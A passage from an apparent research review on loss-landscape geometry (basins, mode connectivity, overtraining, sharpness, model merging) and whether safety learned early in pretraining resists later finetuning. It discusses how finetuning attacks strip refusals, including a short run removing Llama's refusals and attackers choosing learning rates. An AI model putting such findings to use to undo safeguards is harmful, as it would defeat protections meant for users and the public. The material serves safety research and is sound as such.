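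Both sets of results may be right. Qin and colleagues compared ordinary finetuning runs and mostly reported test performance, while Kwok and colleagues added changes of various sizes, some large, and measured loss on the training data. RoBERTa and MultiBERT also differ in more than pretraining length. The simplest explanation is that connectivity improves quickly at first, then gets worse if pretraining continues long enough.

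### How longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Forgetting shows a similar reversal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025; not the group that wrote *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*) found that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after finetuning. They finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training assistants, and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

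The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after finetuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It performed at the level of a model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the drops are small. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, so if the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion to reach the same point.

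The public OLMo checkpoints come from one run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in data. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, which they call *progressive sensitivity*.

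Past some point, the extra damage outweighs the gain from more pretraining, and that point comes sooner when finetuning moves the weights further. A lower finetuning learning rate can postpone it, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

They explain the effect with a network simple enough to solve. It has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so it can only learn a linear map. The map is made up of separate features, which gradient descent learns one after another, from strongest to weakest. The finetuning task uses the same features at different strengths. During finetuning, features already learned in pretraining move to their new strengths, while those not yet learned stay at zero.

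Suppose a feature should have strength 1 for the pretraining task and 3 for the finetuning task. The pretraining loss from this feature is the squared distance from 1:

| | Strength before finetuning | Strength after finetuning | Pretraining loss after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining stops before learning it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pretraining continues until it is learned | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Longer pretraining lowers this feature's loss from 1 to 0, and finetuning then raises it to 4. If the finetuning task had required a strength of 1.5, the final loss would have been 0.25, and learning the feature would have helped. In this model, overtraining occurs only when the finetuning task differs a lot from pretraining.

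Random noise has a similar effect. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise of scale γ then hits the weights of a network with d inputs, the learned feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ,

so features weaker than 2dγ² do more harm than good. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Because the weak features come last, long pretraining eventually reaches the ones that aren't worth having.

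In the toy model, each feature changes independently during finetuning. Once finetuning has converged, the damage to a feature depends only on the gap between its old and new strengths, not on when the network learned it. If a refusal habit worked like one of these features, learning it early would not protect it. Early learning could still help in a language model, but only through something the toy model leaves out, such as interactions between features.

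### Sharpness and the learning rate

Springer and colleagues didn't explain what makes real language models more sensitive. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace much of the increased sensitivity to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining.

In a valley where the loss is ½λx², x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the *sharpness*, or how steeply the sides curve. One gradient step with learning rate η moves the network from x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is above 2/η, each step lands the network higher up the opposite side, and it soon leaves the valley. A network can therefore stay only in valleys with a sharpness below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, but below 2,000 at 0.001, so lowering the learning rate lets training settle into much sharper valleys. Language models train with noisy batches and optimisers that adjust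 the step for each weight, so the rule may hold only loosely for them.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in large models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of their models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a short decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after finetuning jumped at the same time.

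This is suggestive because the developers chose when the decay would start, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. To prove it, they would have to retrain part of a model with a different schedule. The decay also can't fully explain the sensitivity, because in the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate fell to zero, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of decay and of more training tokens are hard to separate.

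Sharpness might also explain the OLMo-1B barriers, though nobody seems to have tested this. If the last checkpoint sits in a sharper region, the same small difference between two finetuning runs would raise the loss between them more.

The finetuning learning rate has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues finetuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of rates and compared them at equal loss on the finetuning data. Higher rates caused more forgetting and moved the models' internal representations further from the originals. Two models can therefore fit the finetuning data equally well but differ in how much they retain from the original model.

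Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent the problem during pretraining. They start from an approximation:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of finetuning)

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses a formula of the same form to describe how models stop refusing. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on pretraining text.

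Their main tool is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, but roughly doubles the computation per step. In a model with 60 million parameters, finetuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after standard pretraining. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse. The measured curvature in the finetuning direction also fell, in line with the formula, though the formula usually overestimated the damage.

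Watts and colleagues then took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM only for the next 50 billion. Compared with the standard recipe, forgetting fell by 31% after finetuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on an instruction dataset. Forgetting didn't fall after finetuning on music data.

Those 50 billion tokens are a little over 1% of the model's training, and they came at the end. This is compatible with early commitment, because a network could settle into a basin early and still move to a flatter or sharper part of it later. But it means that much of a model's resistance to forgetting depends on training after it settles. If refusals behave like general abilities in this respect, the last stretch of pretraining could matter more for their durability than the first.

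That remains a guess, since a flatter loss on web text may do nothing for refusals.

### What is known about larger models

The largest models tested for whether they settle into a basin during pretraining have 1.3 billion parameters, and the evidence at that size comes from averaging copies trained on different text. The largest decoder-only model, the type used in chatbots, tested for consistency between finetunes is OLMo-1B. Studies of forgetting cover larger models, with overtraining experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters and sharpness estimates for one of 8 billion. By comparison, Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, five times as many as the last OLMo-1B checkpoint.

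For larger models, the merged midtraining runs of Olmo 3 suggest that copies that share all of pretraining can be close enough for averaging their weights to work. The runs provide no evidence about copies that split in the first few percent of pretraining.

A direct test would repeat the splitting experiment on a language model at, for example, 1%, 3% and 10% of pretraining. Each split requires two nearly complete pretraining runs. That is infeasible for the largest models but manageable for small ones like those in *Branch-Train-Merge*, which took about two days each to train.

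## Whether finetuning stays in the pretrained basin

The second premise in the case for early safety training is that later finetuning stays in the basin where pretraining ended. This could mean that finetuning usually stays there at the settings people normally use, or that it can't leave at any settings. The difference matters because an attacker can choose the settings. The evidence for the weaker claim is good for image models and mixed for language models. The stronger claim is false, because a large enough learning rate can push a network out of any basin, though this usually has drawbacks. None of the experiments below measured refusals, so they are evidence only about basins.

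### Finetuned copies of one image model

Neyshabur and colleagues finetuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays. They used 50,000 training images of each kind and trained for at least 100 epochs, which gave the copies plenty of time to move away from the pretrained weights. They also trained ResNet-50s from random weights on the same images.

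Two finetuned copies had no loss barrier between them, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than either copy. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. This agrees with the splitting experiments of Frankle and colleagues, in which most networks needed some shared training to end in the same basin.

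The finetuned copies also ended closer together:

| Images | Distance between two finetuned copies | Distance between two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Distance alone probably doesn't explain the missing barriers. The two X-ray networks trained from scratch were only 255 apart and still had a barrier between them.

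In the most relevant test of the second premise, Neyshabur and colleagues finetuned copies of a network on different kinds of image and measured accuracy along the line between them, for example between a clip-art copy and a photograph copy. Accuracy rose in the middle, which suggests that all the copies shared one basin. However, the photographs, clip art and drawings showed the same 345 types of object, so the copies were learning compatible tasks, whereas a model trained to refuse a request and a copy trained to answer it are learning contradictory ones.

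These lines join finetuned copies to each other, but the second premise is about the pretrained model. Before finetuning, the pretrained network does badly on the new task because its output layer is new and random, so it isn't in a low-loss region for that task. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that pretraining enters its final basin partway through and that finetuning stays in it, because finetuning from an earlier pretraining checkpoint can work just as well as from the last. But the benefit of further pretraining levelled off around epoch 10 for drawings and epoch 60 for photographs and clip art. If the levelling off marked entry into the basin, it should have happened at about the same epoch for every task.

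The mistakes of two finetuned copies don't show clearly how alike the copies are. On clip art, only one of the two copies was right on 1,203 images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the finetuned copies also made fewer mistakes overall. Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, only one network was wrong on 28% for the finetuned pair and 23% for the pair trained from scratch.

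Language models don't always follow the same pattern. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* presents its separate groups of finetuned BERT models as a counterexample to the image results. To find the groups, the researchers used a stricter measure than the barrier, called the *convexity gap*, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss starts at 1.0, falls to 0.5, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.5 again and ends at 1.0. The barrier between the endpoints is zero because the loss never rises above 1.0, but the convexity gap is 0.3 because the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8 between the two dips.

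### Averaging as a test

Model merging is a way to look for barriers with little compute, because the average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them. Suppose a network has a single weight, and two copies of it have weights of −1 and 1. If they sit on opposite sides of one valley, their average is at the bottom, at 0, and has a lower loss than either copy. If they are at the bottoms of two different valleys, the average is on the ridge between them and has a higher loss. With more than two models, the average can have a high loss even if the loss is low between every pair.

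Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged many finetuned copies of large image models. The copies differed in settings such as learning rate, length of training and how the images were altered. A *uniform soup* is the average of every copy. A *greedy soup* leaves out copies that don't help:

1. Rank the copies by accuracy on held-out images, and start with the best.
2. Add the next copy to the average.
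3. Keep it if held-out accuracy doesn't fall, and otherwise drop it.
4. Repeat for the remaining copies.

Among 72 copies of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, the best scored 80.4% on ImageNet. The greedy soup kept five of them and scored 81.0%. For a larger model, ViT-G, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 copies and scored 90.94%, a record at the time. The copy that did best on the held-out images scored 90.72%.

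The greedy soups are weak evidence about basins, because the procedure selects copies that average well. A copy may also be dropped because it is a worse model, not because it is in another basin. The uniform soup of CLIP copies is more informative, because it averaged all 72, including the poor ones, and still scored 80.0%. The loss can't have been high at the centre of the group, though there could have been barriers between some pairs. Wortsman and colleagues did find barriers, mainly when they finetuned at high learning rates.

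The gains were smaller for language models. Wortsman and colleagues finetuned 32 copies of BERT and of T5 on each of four text-classification tasks. Greedy soups improved BERT's scores by 0 to 0.7 points and T5's by 0.1 to 1.4. A greedy soup starts with the best copy and can't score lower than that copy on the held-out data, so a gain of zero is no evidence that the copies share a basin.

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) studied where finetuned models lie in weight space. Models finetuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, and models finetuned on the same task form a larger one, according to a summary of Gueta's talk at the WiDS TLV conference. Gueta and colleagues also report that any model inside one of these regions performs well. A model whose weights lie between those of two finetuned models can match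 or beat both, sometimes even on tasks that neither was trained for.

These clusters suggest that finetuning can still matter when a model stays in its basin. The dataset changes the weights in a recognisable way, even when models trained on different datasets can be averaged. A chatbot finetuned on harmful examples could likewise move to its own cluster without crossing a loss barrier.

### Which finetuned models merge badly

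More recent work asks why some finetuned models merge well and others don't. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, found that much depends on the amount of noise in training, which they summarise as

noise scale = learning rate ÷ (batch size × (1 − momentum)).

Momentum is the share of earlier steps that carries over into the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and momentum of 0.9, the noise scale is about 0.008. Halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate would double the noise scale.

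Merging works best at a moderate noise scale. In one test on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks that had split from a shared run. At a learning rate of 0.2, averaging a pair raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 points. At 0.01 the gain was only 0.2 points, although the individual networks were about as accurate as those trained at 0.2. Merging failed at very high rates. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from higher learning rates in a small language model trained on children's stories.

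A small gain from merging has two possible causes. At low noise, the copies probably stay so alike that averaging them adds little. At very high noise, a loss barrier may separate them. Merging scores alone can't always distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to measure the loss along the line between the copies.

Zhang and colleagues also finetuned copies of CLIP on two tasks, one using satellite images and the other aerial scenes, and merged them by adding up their changes to the original weights. The best merges came from two copies trained at the same moderate learning rate of 0.00003. A copy trained at 0.0001, only about three times higher, merged badly with copies trained at any other rate.

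Researchers disagree about whether poor merging is due to one model or to the combination. *Will it Merge?* (2026) tests LoRA updates by merging each one with a random selection of others and measuring how much of its performance on its own task it retains. Scores vary widely, and the paper reports that they depend mainly on the update itself, not on its partners. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, conclude that success depends on both the merging method and the partner tasks. The best predictors of success varied across the five methods they compared, and the most consistent was how well the two tasks' gradients aligned.

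The result on gradients fits an account in Crisostomi's thesis that treats the change finetuning makes to the weights as roughly a gradient of the task's loss. If two tasks push the weights in opposite directions, adding the changes cancels some of what each model learned. Refusal training and training on harmful answers presumably conflict in this way. Merging the two resulting models might produce one that does badly at one or both tasks, even without a loss barrier between them, because the changes cancel and leave the merged model close to the original.

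*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes finetuned models as sometimes settling in separate "sub-basins" of the pretrained basin, with barriers between them. Under the stricter definition of a basin, two models with a barrier between them can't be in the same one. But the survey's description is consistent with each finetuned model connecting to the pretrained model by a straight line of low loss, even though the line between the two finetuned models crosses a barrier. Each finetuned model could then share a basin with the pretrained model without sharing one with the other finetuned model.

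### What a successful merge proves

A successful merge shows that the loss on the tested data is low at one point between the models. The models are linearly connected if the loss also stays low along the rest of the line between them.

A good merge doesn't show that the models work in the same way. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gain from merging grew as the networks' internal features became less alike. This makes sense because averaging can only help if the models differ. So a good merge doesn't rule out quite different behaviour in the two models, including different rates of refusal.

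Model soups also don't show that finetuning always stays in one basin. People who want to merge models choose settings that give accurate models, and those settings also tend to keep copies close together. The copies that Wortsman and colleagues found across a barrier were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure left them out. Model soups support the claim that useful finetuning usually stays in one basin, but they provide little evidence about what an attacker could do with other settings.

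### Learning rates large enough to leave

The learning rate is the most obvious setting to change. The rule that limits how sharp a valley pretraining can settle in applies here too: in a valley of curvature h, the learning rate must stay below 2/h. For h = 10, the limit is 0.2. Each step multiplies a weight's position, measured from the bottom, by 1 − 10 × the learning rate, so a weight that starts at 1 moves as follows:

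| Learning rate | Factor per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.38 | 5.06 |

At a learning rate of 0.25, even a network that starts very close to the bottom of the valley soon leaves it. If the network starts 0.01 from the bottom and the rim is 5 away, it passes the rim on step 16.

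A real network's loss has different curvature in different directions. At a learning rate of 0.25, the network would overshoot by more with each step along a direction with a curvature of 10, but would settle normally along one with a curvature of 1. Curvature also varies from place to place, so a network that overshoots might settle in a flatter part of the same basin. A learning rate above 2/h, where h is the curvature, therefore prevents the network from settling at that particular point but doesn't necessarily push it out of the basin.

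Neyshabur and colleagues saw something like this instability. Their pretrained network failed to converge on the chest X-rays at a learning rate of 0.1, while networks trained from scratch converged. The pretrained weights may have been in a more sharply curved region of the loss surface, but this is a guess because they didn't measure the curvature there.

In the comments on Kirk's post about path dependence, a reader asked whether enough pretraining could create a "point of no return", after which no finetuning could push a model out of its basin, even at very high learning rates and on an unrelated task. Kirk replied that such a point probably exists if finetuning uses only small learning rates, but that a model can definitely leave the basin if any learning rate is allowed. A huge rate would in effect reset the model to random weights. Kirk added that anyone who wants to make good use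 of the pretrained model probably wants to stay in the basin.

The second half of this answer is hard to dispute, but the first half is less certain. The 2/h limit describes a network near the bottom of a valley in the loss it is training on. Finetuning changes the data and therefore the loss, so the bottom of a valley for web text may be on a slope for the new task. A network can go down that slope in small steps for as long as training continues, so small learning rates don't guarantee that it stays in the low-loss region for its original data. The BERT models also split into separate basins at standard settings, although Kirk would attribute this to BERT's short pretraining.

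### The cost of leaving

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, tested what happens when an image model leaves that basin. They wanted to combine the predictions of varied networks, but copies finetuned from one pretrained model tend to be too similar. On CIFAR-100, combining the predictions of five such copies gave 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for five networks pretrained separately.

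To get more variety, they finetuned one network and then kept training it in cycles, saving a copy at the end of each. Each cycle began with a higher learning rate, to move the network away from its current weights, and ended with a low one, to let it settle. With low rates, the first and fifth copies had no barrier between them. With high rates and long cycles, accuracy dropped along the line between those copies, so the network had left the basin.

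From cycle to cycle, accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum, while accuracy on test images fell. The drop was largest when the network left the pretrained basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the network was overfitting to the new images and losing the benefit of pretraining.

Repeated finetuning also moved the network further than separate runs did. When every later copy started from the first finetuned network instead of the previous copy, the copies stayed much closer to the basin and lost less accuracy at the same high learning rates. A chatbot that several people finetune in turn is more like the repeated finetuning case, so testing one round of finetuning may underestimate how far the chatbot eventually moves.

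It isn't clear that leaving the basin has to do so much damage. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say their methods may explore the area outside the basin badly, and they suspect this is because training used only the new task and not the original one. Results from Lubana and colleagues offer some support for this. Their method for breaking the box habit deliberately pushed a network across a barrier, and the network could still recognise most of the objects afterwards. A directed push, or a mixture of old and new data, might therefore move a language model out of its basin with less damage than a high learning rate would.

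The loss of capability from leaving the basin matters to an attacker only if removing the model's refusals requires leaving it. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs it to stay capable, so resetting its weights would be pointless. But the five-step run that removed many of Llama's refusals barely moved the weights and probably didn't take the model out of its basin.

### Noise that favours flatter regions

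Noise in training might also keep a network where it is, even without a loss barrier. Separately trained networks are usually connected by curved paths of low loss, but training rarely moves along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to *entropic barriers*, stretches of a path where the loss stays level but the surrounding landscape becomes more sharply curved.

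They explain the idea with a valley whose floor is perfectly level:

loss = ½g(y)x²

Here y is the position along the floor, x is the distance up the side, and g(y) is the curvature of the sides at that position. On the floor, x and the loss are both zero, so nothing pushes the network along y. But the random choice of training examples keeps knocking the network slightly up the sides. Away from the floor, the loss is lower where the sides are less steep, so the gradient also moves the network slightly along the valley towards the wider part, and these small movements add up over many steps.

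If T is the strength of the noise, the average value of x² is T/g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues work out that the network behaves as if the floor had a height of

T ln g(y).

Doubling the curvature raises this effective height by T ln 2, or about 0.69T, because ln(2g) = ln g + ln 2. In the long run, this makes the network half as likely to be at a given point in the narrow part as at a given point in the wide part.

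(The exact constant depends on the number of steep directions. With a single one, and the factor of ½ in the loss, the calculation actually gives ½T ln g. Two equally steep directions give the full T ln g.)

A factor of two wouldn't confine a network, but networks have many steep directions. If the curvature doubles in 20 of them, each point in the narrow part is about 1,000 times less likely by the same calculation. This is presumably why Di Carlo and colleagues describe crossing such a barrier as extremely unlikely, although nothing strictly prevents it.

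T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a higher learning rate pushes the network more strongly towards flat regions, unless it is so high that the network leaves the valley.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and found low-loss paths between the trained networks. The loss was level along most of each path, and often lower than at the ends. The curvature rose sharply away from the ends, and it rose in all the directions they measured.

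They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them. The networks moved back towards the nearer end, even when this slightly increased the loss. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, had a stronger effect than plain SGD.

After every 15 training steps, the researchers moved the network back to the nearest point on the path. Without this correction, the networks left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows that noise pushes networks back along these particular paths, but not that they have no other way out.

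Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiment with a ResNet-20, measuring both loss and curvature on the line between siblings. Both had a hump when the siblings split early. With later splits, the hump in the loss shrank quickly, while the hump in the curvature lasted longer. They found the same pattern in a much deeper ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100. They compared the humps by dividing each quantity's highest value on the line by its lowest. This comparison is rough, since there is no reason to expect equal ratios of loss and curvature to mean equally strong barriers.

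If the pattern is real, a network first commits to a region of low loss, and noise then confines it to a smaller part of that region. Even if two siblings have no loss barrier between them, further training could be unlikely to take either one to the other's position. Merging two siblings successfully also doesn't show that training could have reached the midpoint between them, because averaging their weights computes that point directly.

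Entropic barriers give the second premise some support, because they could stop a model from drifting during ordinary finetuning. But they were measured in image networks that kept training on the same task, where the loss along the path was almost constant. Finetuning on a new task usually creates a slope in the loss, and the push from noise has to compete with it. Developers often finetune at low learning rates, which would weaken that push. Harmful examples probably create a steep slope, and a run of five steps leaves very little time for noise to push the model back.

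## Whether traits taught earlier survive ordinary finetuning better

The fourth premise in the case for early safety training is that safety learned early is harder to remove than safety learned late. Finetuning on harmless data is a gentler test of this than an attack, because the data doesn't directly train the model to stop refusing. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. They measured how well a trait lasts, and none reports a loss barrier, so their results are only indirect evidence about basins.

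A model may keep its refusals longer simply because it saw more safety data in total. To show that timing matters, researchers have to give models the same data at different stages of training, and few have done so.

### Adding safety data to pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had first scored for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. They dealt with the harmful text in four ways:

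- They rewrote moderately harmful documents to explain the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- They turned the worst documents into dialogues that end in a refusal.
- They turned those dialogues into articles about why the requests were wrong, which they call moral education.
- They inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when a passage was turning harmful.

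Every model then had the same post-training, which included refusal training, followed by ordinary finetuning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after finetuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
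| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made matters slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never met harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. (Research on deliberate attacks uses filtering for a different purpose, to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.)

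Before the mathematics finetuning, the models had similar attack success rates. Maini and colleagues describe all of these rates as near zero, but they also say the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled after the finetuning, which would put it at about 10% beforehand. In either case, a safety test run right after post-training would have missed most of the difference that appeared after the finetuning.

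Differences between the base models may explain much of this. Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After post-training and then finetuning on mathematics, the rates were 38.8% and 8.4%, so each model ended up close to its rate at the end of pretraining. The comparison is rough because the base models had to continue text, whereas the later models had to answer a request. But it suggests that finetuning undid much of the post-training in both models, and that the safety-pretrained model returned to safer behavior because it had been safer before post-training. That would be a real advantage, but it would only require early safety data to make the base model safer by the end of pretraining, not to make that safety harder to remove.

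One comparison looks more like a test of timing, but it also varies the amount and kind of data. After finetuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model with warning tags in pretraining and about 30% for the model with tags only in post-training. The second model had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten documents, the refusals and the moral education, and it must have seen far less tagged text.

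### Starting the safety data at different points

Sam and colleagues directly varied when safety data was introduced. They used the same data and model size, pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens, and added the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until the safety data was added, so the "never" model is the filtered kind that did badly in the earlier work. The study had no model trained on ordinary web text. Comparisons with "never" probably make the safety data look somewhat better than comparisons with normal practice would.

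The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. In standard top-k decoding, the program picks each token at random from the likeliest few, here ten. The alternative, called SafeBeam, uses the warning tag:

1. Keep several partial answers at once and extend each by one token.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next.
3. Throw away the half of the candidates for which the tag is most likely.
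4. Keep the likeliest of the rest, and repeat.

| Test | Safest start, standard decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After finetuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to break refusals | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The third row tests the fourth premise, and under standard decoding the earliest start didn't give the best result. It may have come close, since the paper's text puts the best start at roughly 20% but the caption of the relevant figure says 0% or 20%. The error bars for standard decoding come from five random seeds. The SafeBeam results have none because that method is deterministic, so the seeds evidently changed only how answers were sampled. It is unknown how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

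Starting earlier also meant seeing more safety data. The model that started at 0% had it in the mix for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but note that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That suggests quantity isn't the whole explanation, but more data may still have helped while an early start hurt, with the two effects balancing at around 20%.

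Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations were better at telling safe text from harmful text the earlier the safety data began, especially with warning tags. So the models that distinguished the two most clearly internally weren't the safest under standard decoding. This fits the earlier finding that a model can still recognise harm after its late layers stop turning that recognition into a refusal. SafeBeam reads that recognition directly through the tag, which is presumably why it benefits from the earliest start.

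Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data at the very beginning, before a model knows much about language, might teach only shallow rules. They didn't test this hypothesis.

With SafeBeam, the study found that safety interventions mostly worked better the earlier they began, but with the decoding that most people would use, a delayed start was at least as good. Later papers have simplified this result. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) cites it for much the same claim.

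### Equal after post-training, different later

Feng and colleagues ran the most careful tests of early exposure, though not on safety. They pretrained models on general web text, with or without some of the data intended for post-training, then post-trained them on that data, and finally finetuned them on something else. The post-training data was either text about music or a set of instructions with answers. The final finetuning used chemistry, music or instructions, always different from the post-training data. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, and a smaller set of experiments used models with one billion parameters.

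In the first experiment, models saw different fractions of a music dataset once during pretraining, from none of it to all of it. Each model was then trained on that dataset until its loss on held-out music stopped falling. At that point, the models were almost equally good at music, but when they were then finetuned on chemistry, those that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it.

A model can also forget less because it has learned less of the new task. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues repeated the finetuning at many learning rates and plotted the loss on the old task against the loss on the new one. They compared only the best trade-offs from each kind of pretraining. Early exposure gave better trade-offs in all four combinations of datasets, and the pattern was similar in the one-billion-parameter models.

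The models with early exposure had trained on more music in total, so a second experiment held the total constant. Each model trained on every piece of music exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training changed. Putting more of the music into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after finetuning on chemistry.

The exact position of the best split is less clear. Feng and colleagues say that retention improved consistently as the pretraining share rose, which on its own would favour putting everything into pretraining, but they also say that the best split was at neither extreme. The two statements fit together most easily if the best split is a compromise between performance before and after later finetuning. A chatbot developer has to care about both, since the model also needs to refuse reliably on the day of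 its release.

This is the best evidence that the timing of training itself affects how long a trait lasts, because the amount of data can't explain the result. It has two gaps as evidence about safety. The researchers measured loss, not how often a model refuses. The only behaviour they taught was following instructions, which most later finetuning data reinforces, whereas a model may get no further practice in refusing.

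They also tried two changes to post-training. Replay mixed 1% of general web text into the post-training data, and dropout switched off random units during training so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any of them. Both reduced later forgetting and added to the benefit of early exposure, although replay improved retention less in the larger model. So a developer can make post-training more durable without changing pretraining.

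### Features that later finetuning does not use

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used to study overtraining. In Springer and colleagues' model, the damage to a feature didn't depend on when the network had learned it. Feng and colleagues add features that only the post-training task uses, which makes the timing matter.

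Because the network learns strong features first, a little early exposure can be enough for it to learn the special feature. If 5% of the pretraining mix comes from the post-training task, the network learns a special feature of strength 2 about as fast as it would learn one of strength 0.1 in the general text. Without early exposure, the special feature has zero strength in the pretraining data, so the network doesn't learn it, and post-training can't create it afterwards. Post-training then has to change features that other tasks share.

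Suppose there is one shared feature and one special feature. Pretraining and the later finetuning both want the shared feature at strength 1, while post-training wants it at 3. Post-training also wants the special feature at 2, and the other tasks don't use it. The loss on the post-training task is the sum of the squared gaps:

| | Strengths after post-training (shared, special) | Loss | Strengths after finetuning | Loss |
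|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure | 3, 0 | 4 | 1, 0 | 8 |
| Early exposure | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 2 | 4 |

Finetuning resets the shared feature in both networks. It leaves the special feature alone, because nothing in the finetuning data activates it.

The example also shows a weakness in the explanation. Both networks lose 4 during finetuning, and the one with early exposure is ahead only because it was already ahead after post-training. The paper's theorem is consistent with this, since it guarantees only that the network without early exposure forgets at least as much. In the music experiments, however, the models were almost equal after post-training and separated later. The linear model plausibly explains why early exposure helps, but not why the benefit doesn't appear until the next stage.

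If refusals do depend on special features, harmless finetuning might well leave those features unchanged. But training on answers to harmful requests would activate them, so the theory gives no reason to expect refusals to survive that training.

### Alignment data at the end of pretraining

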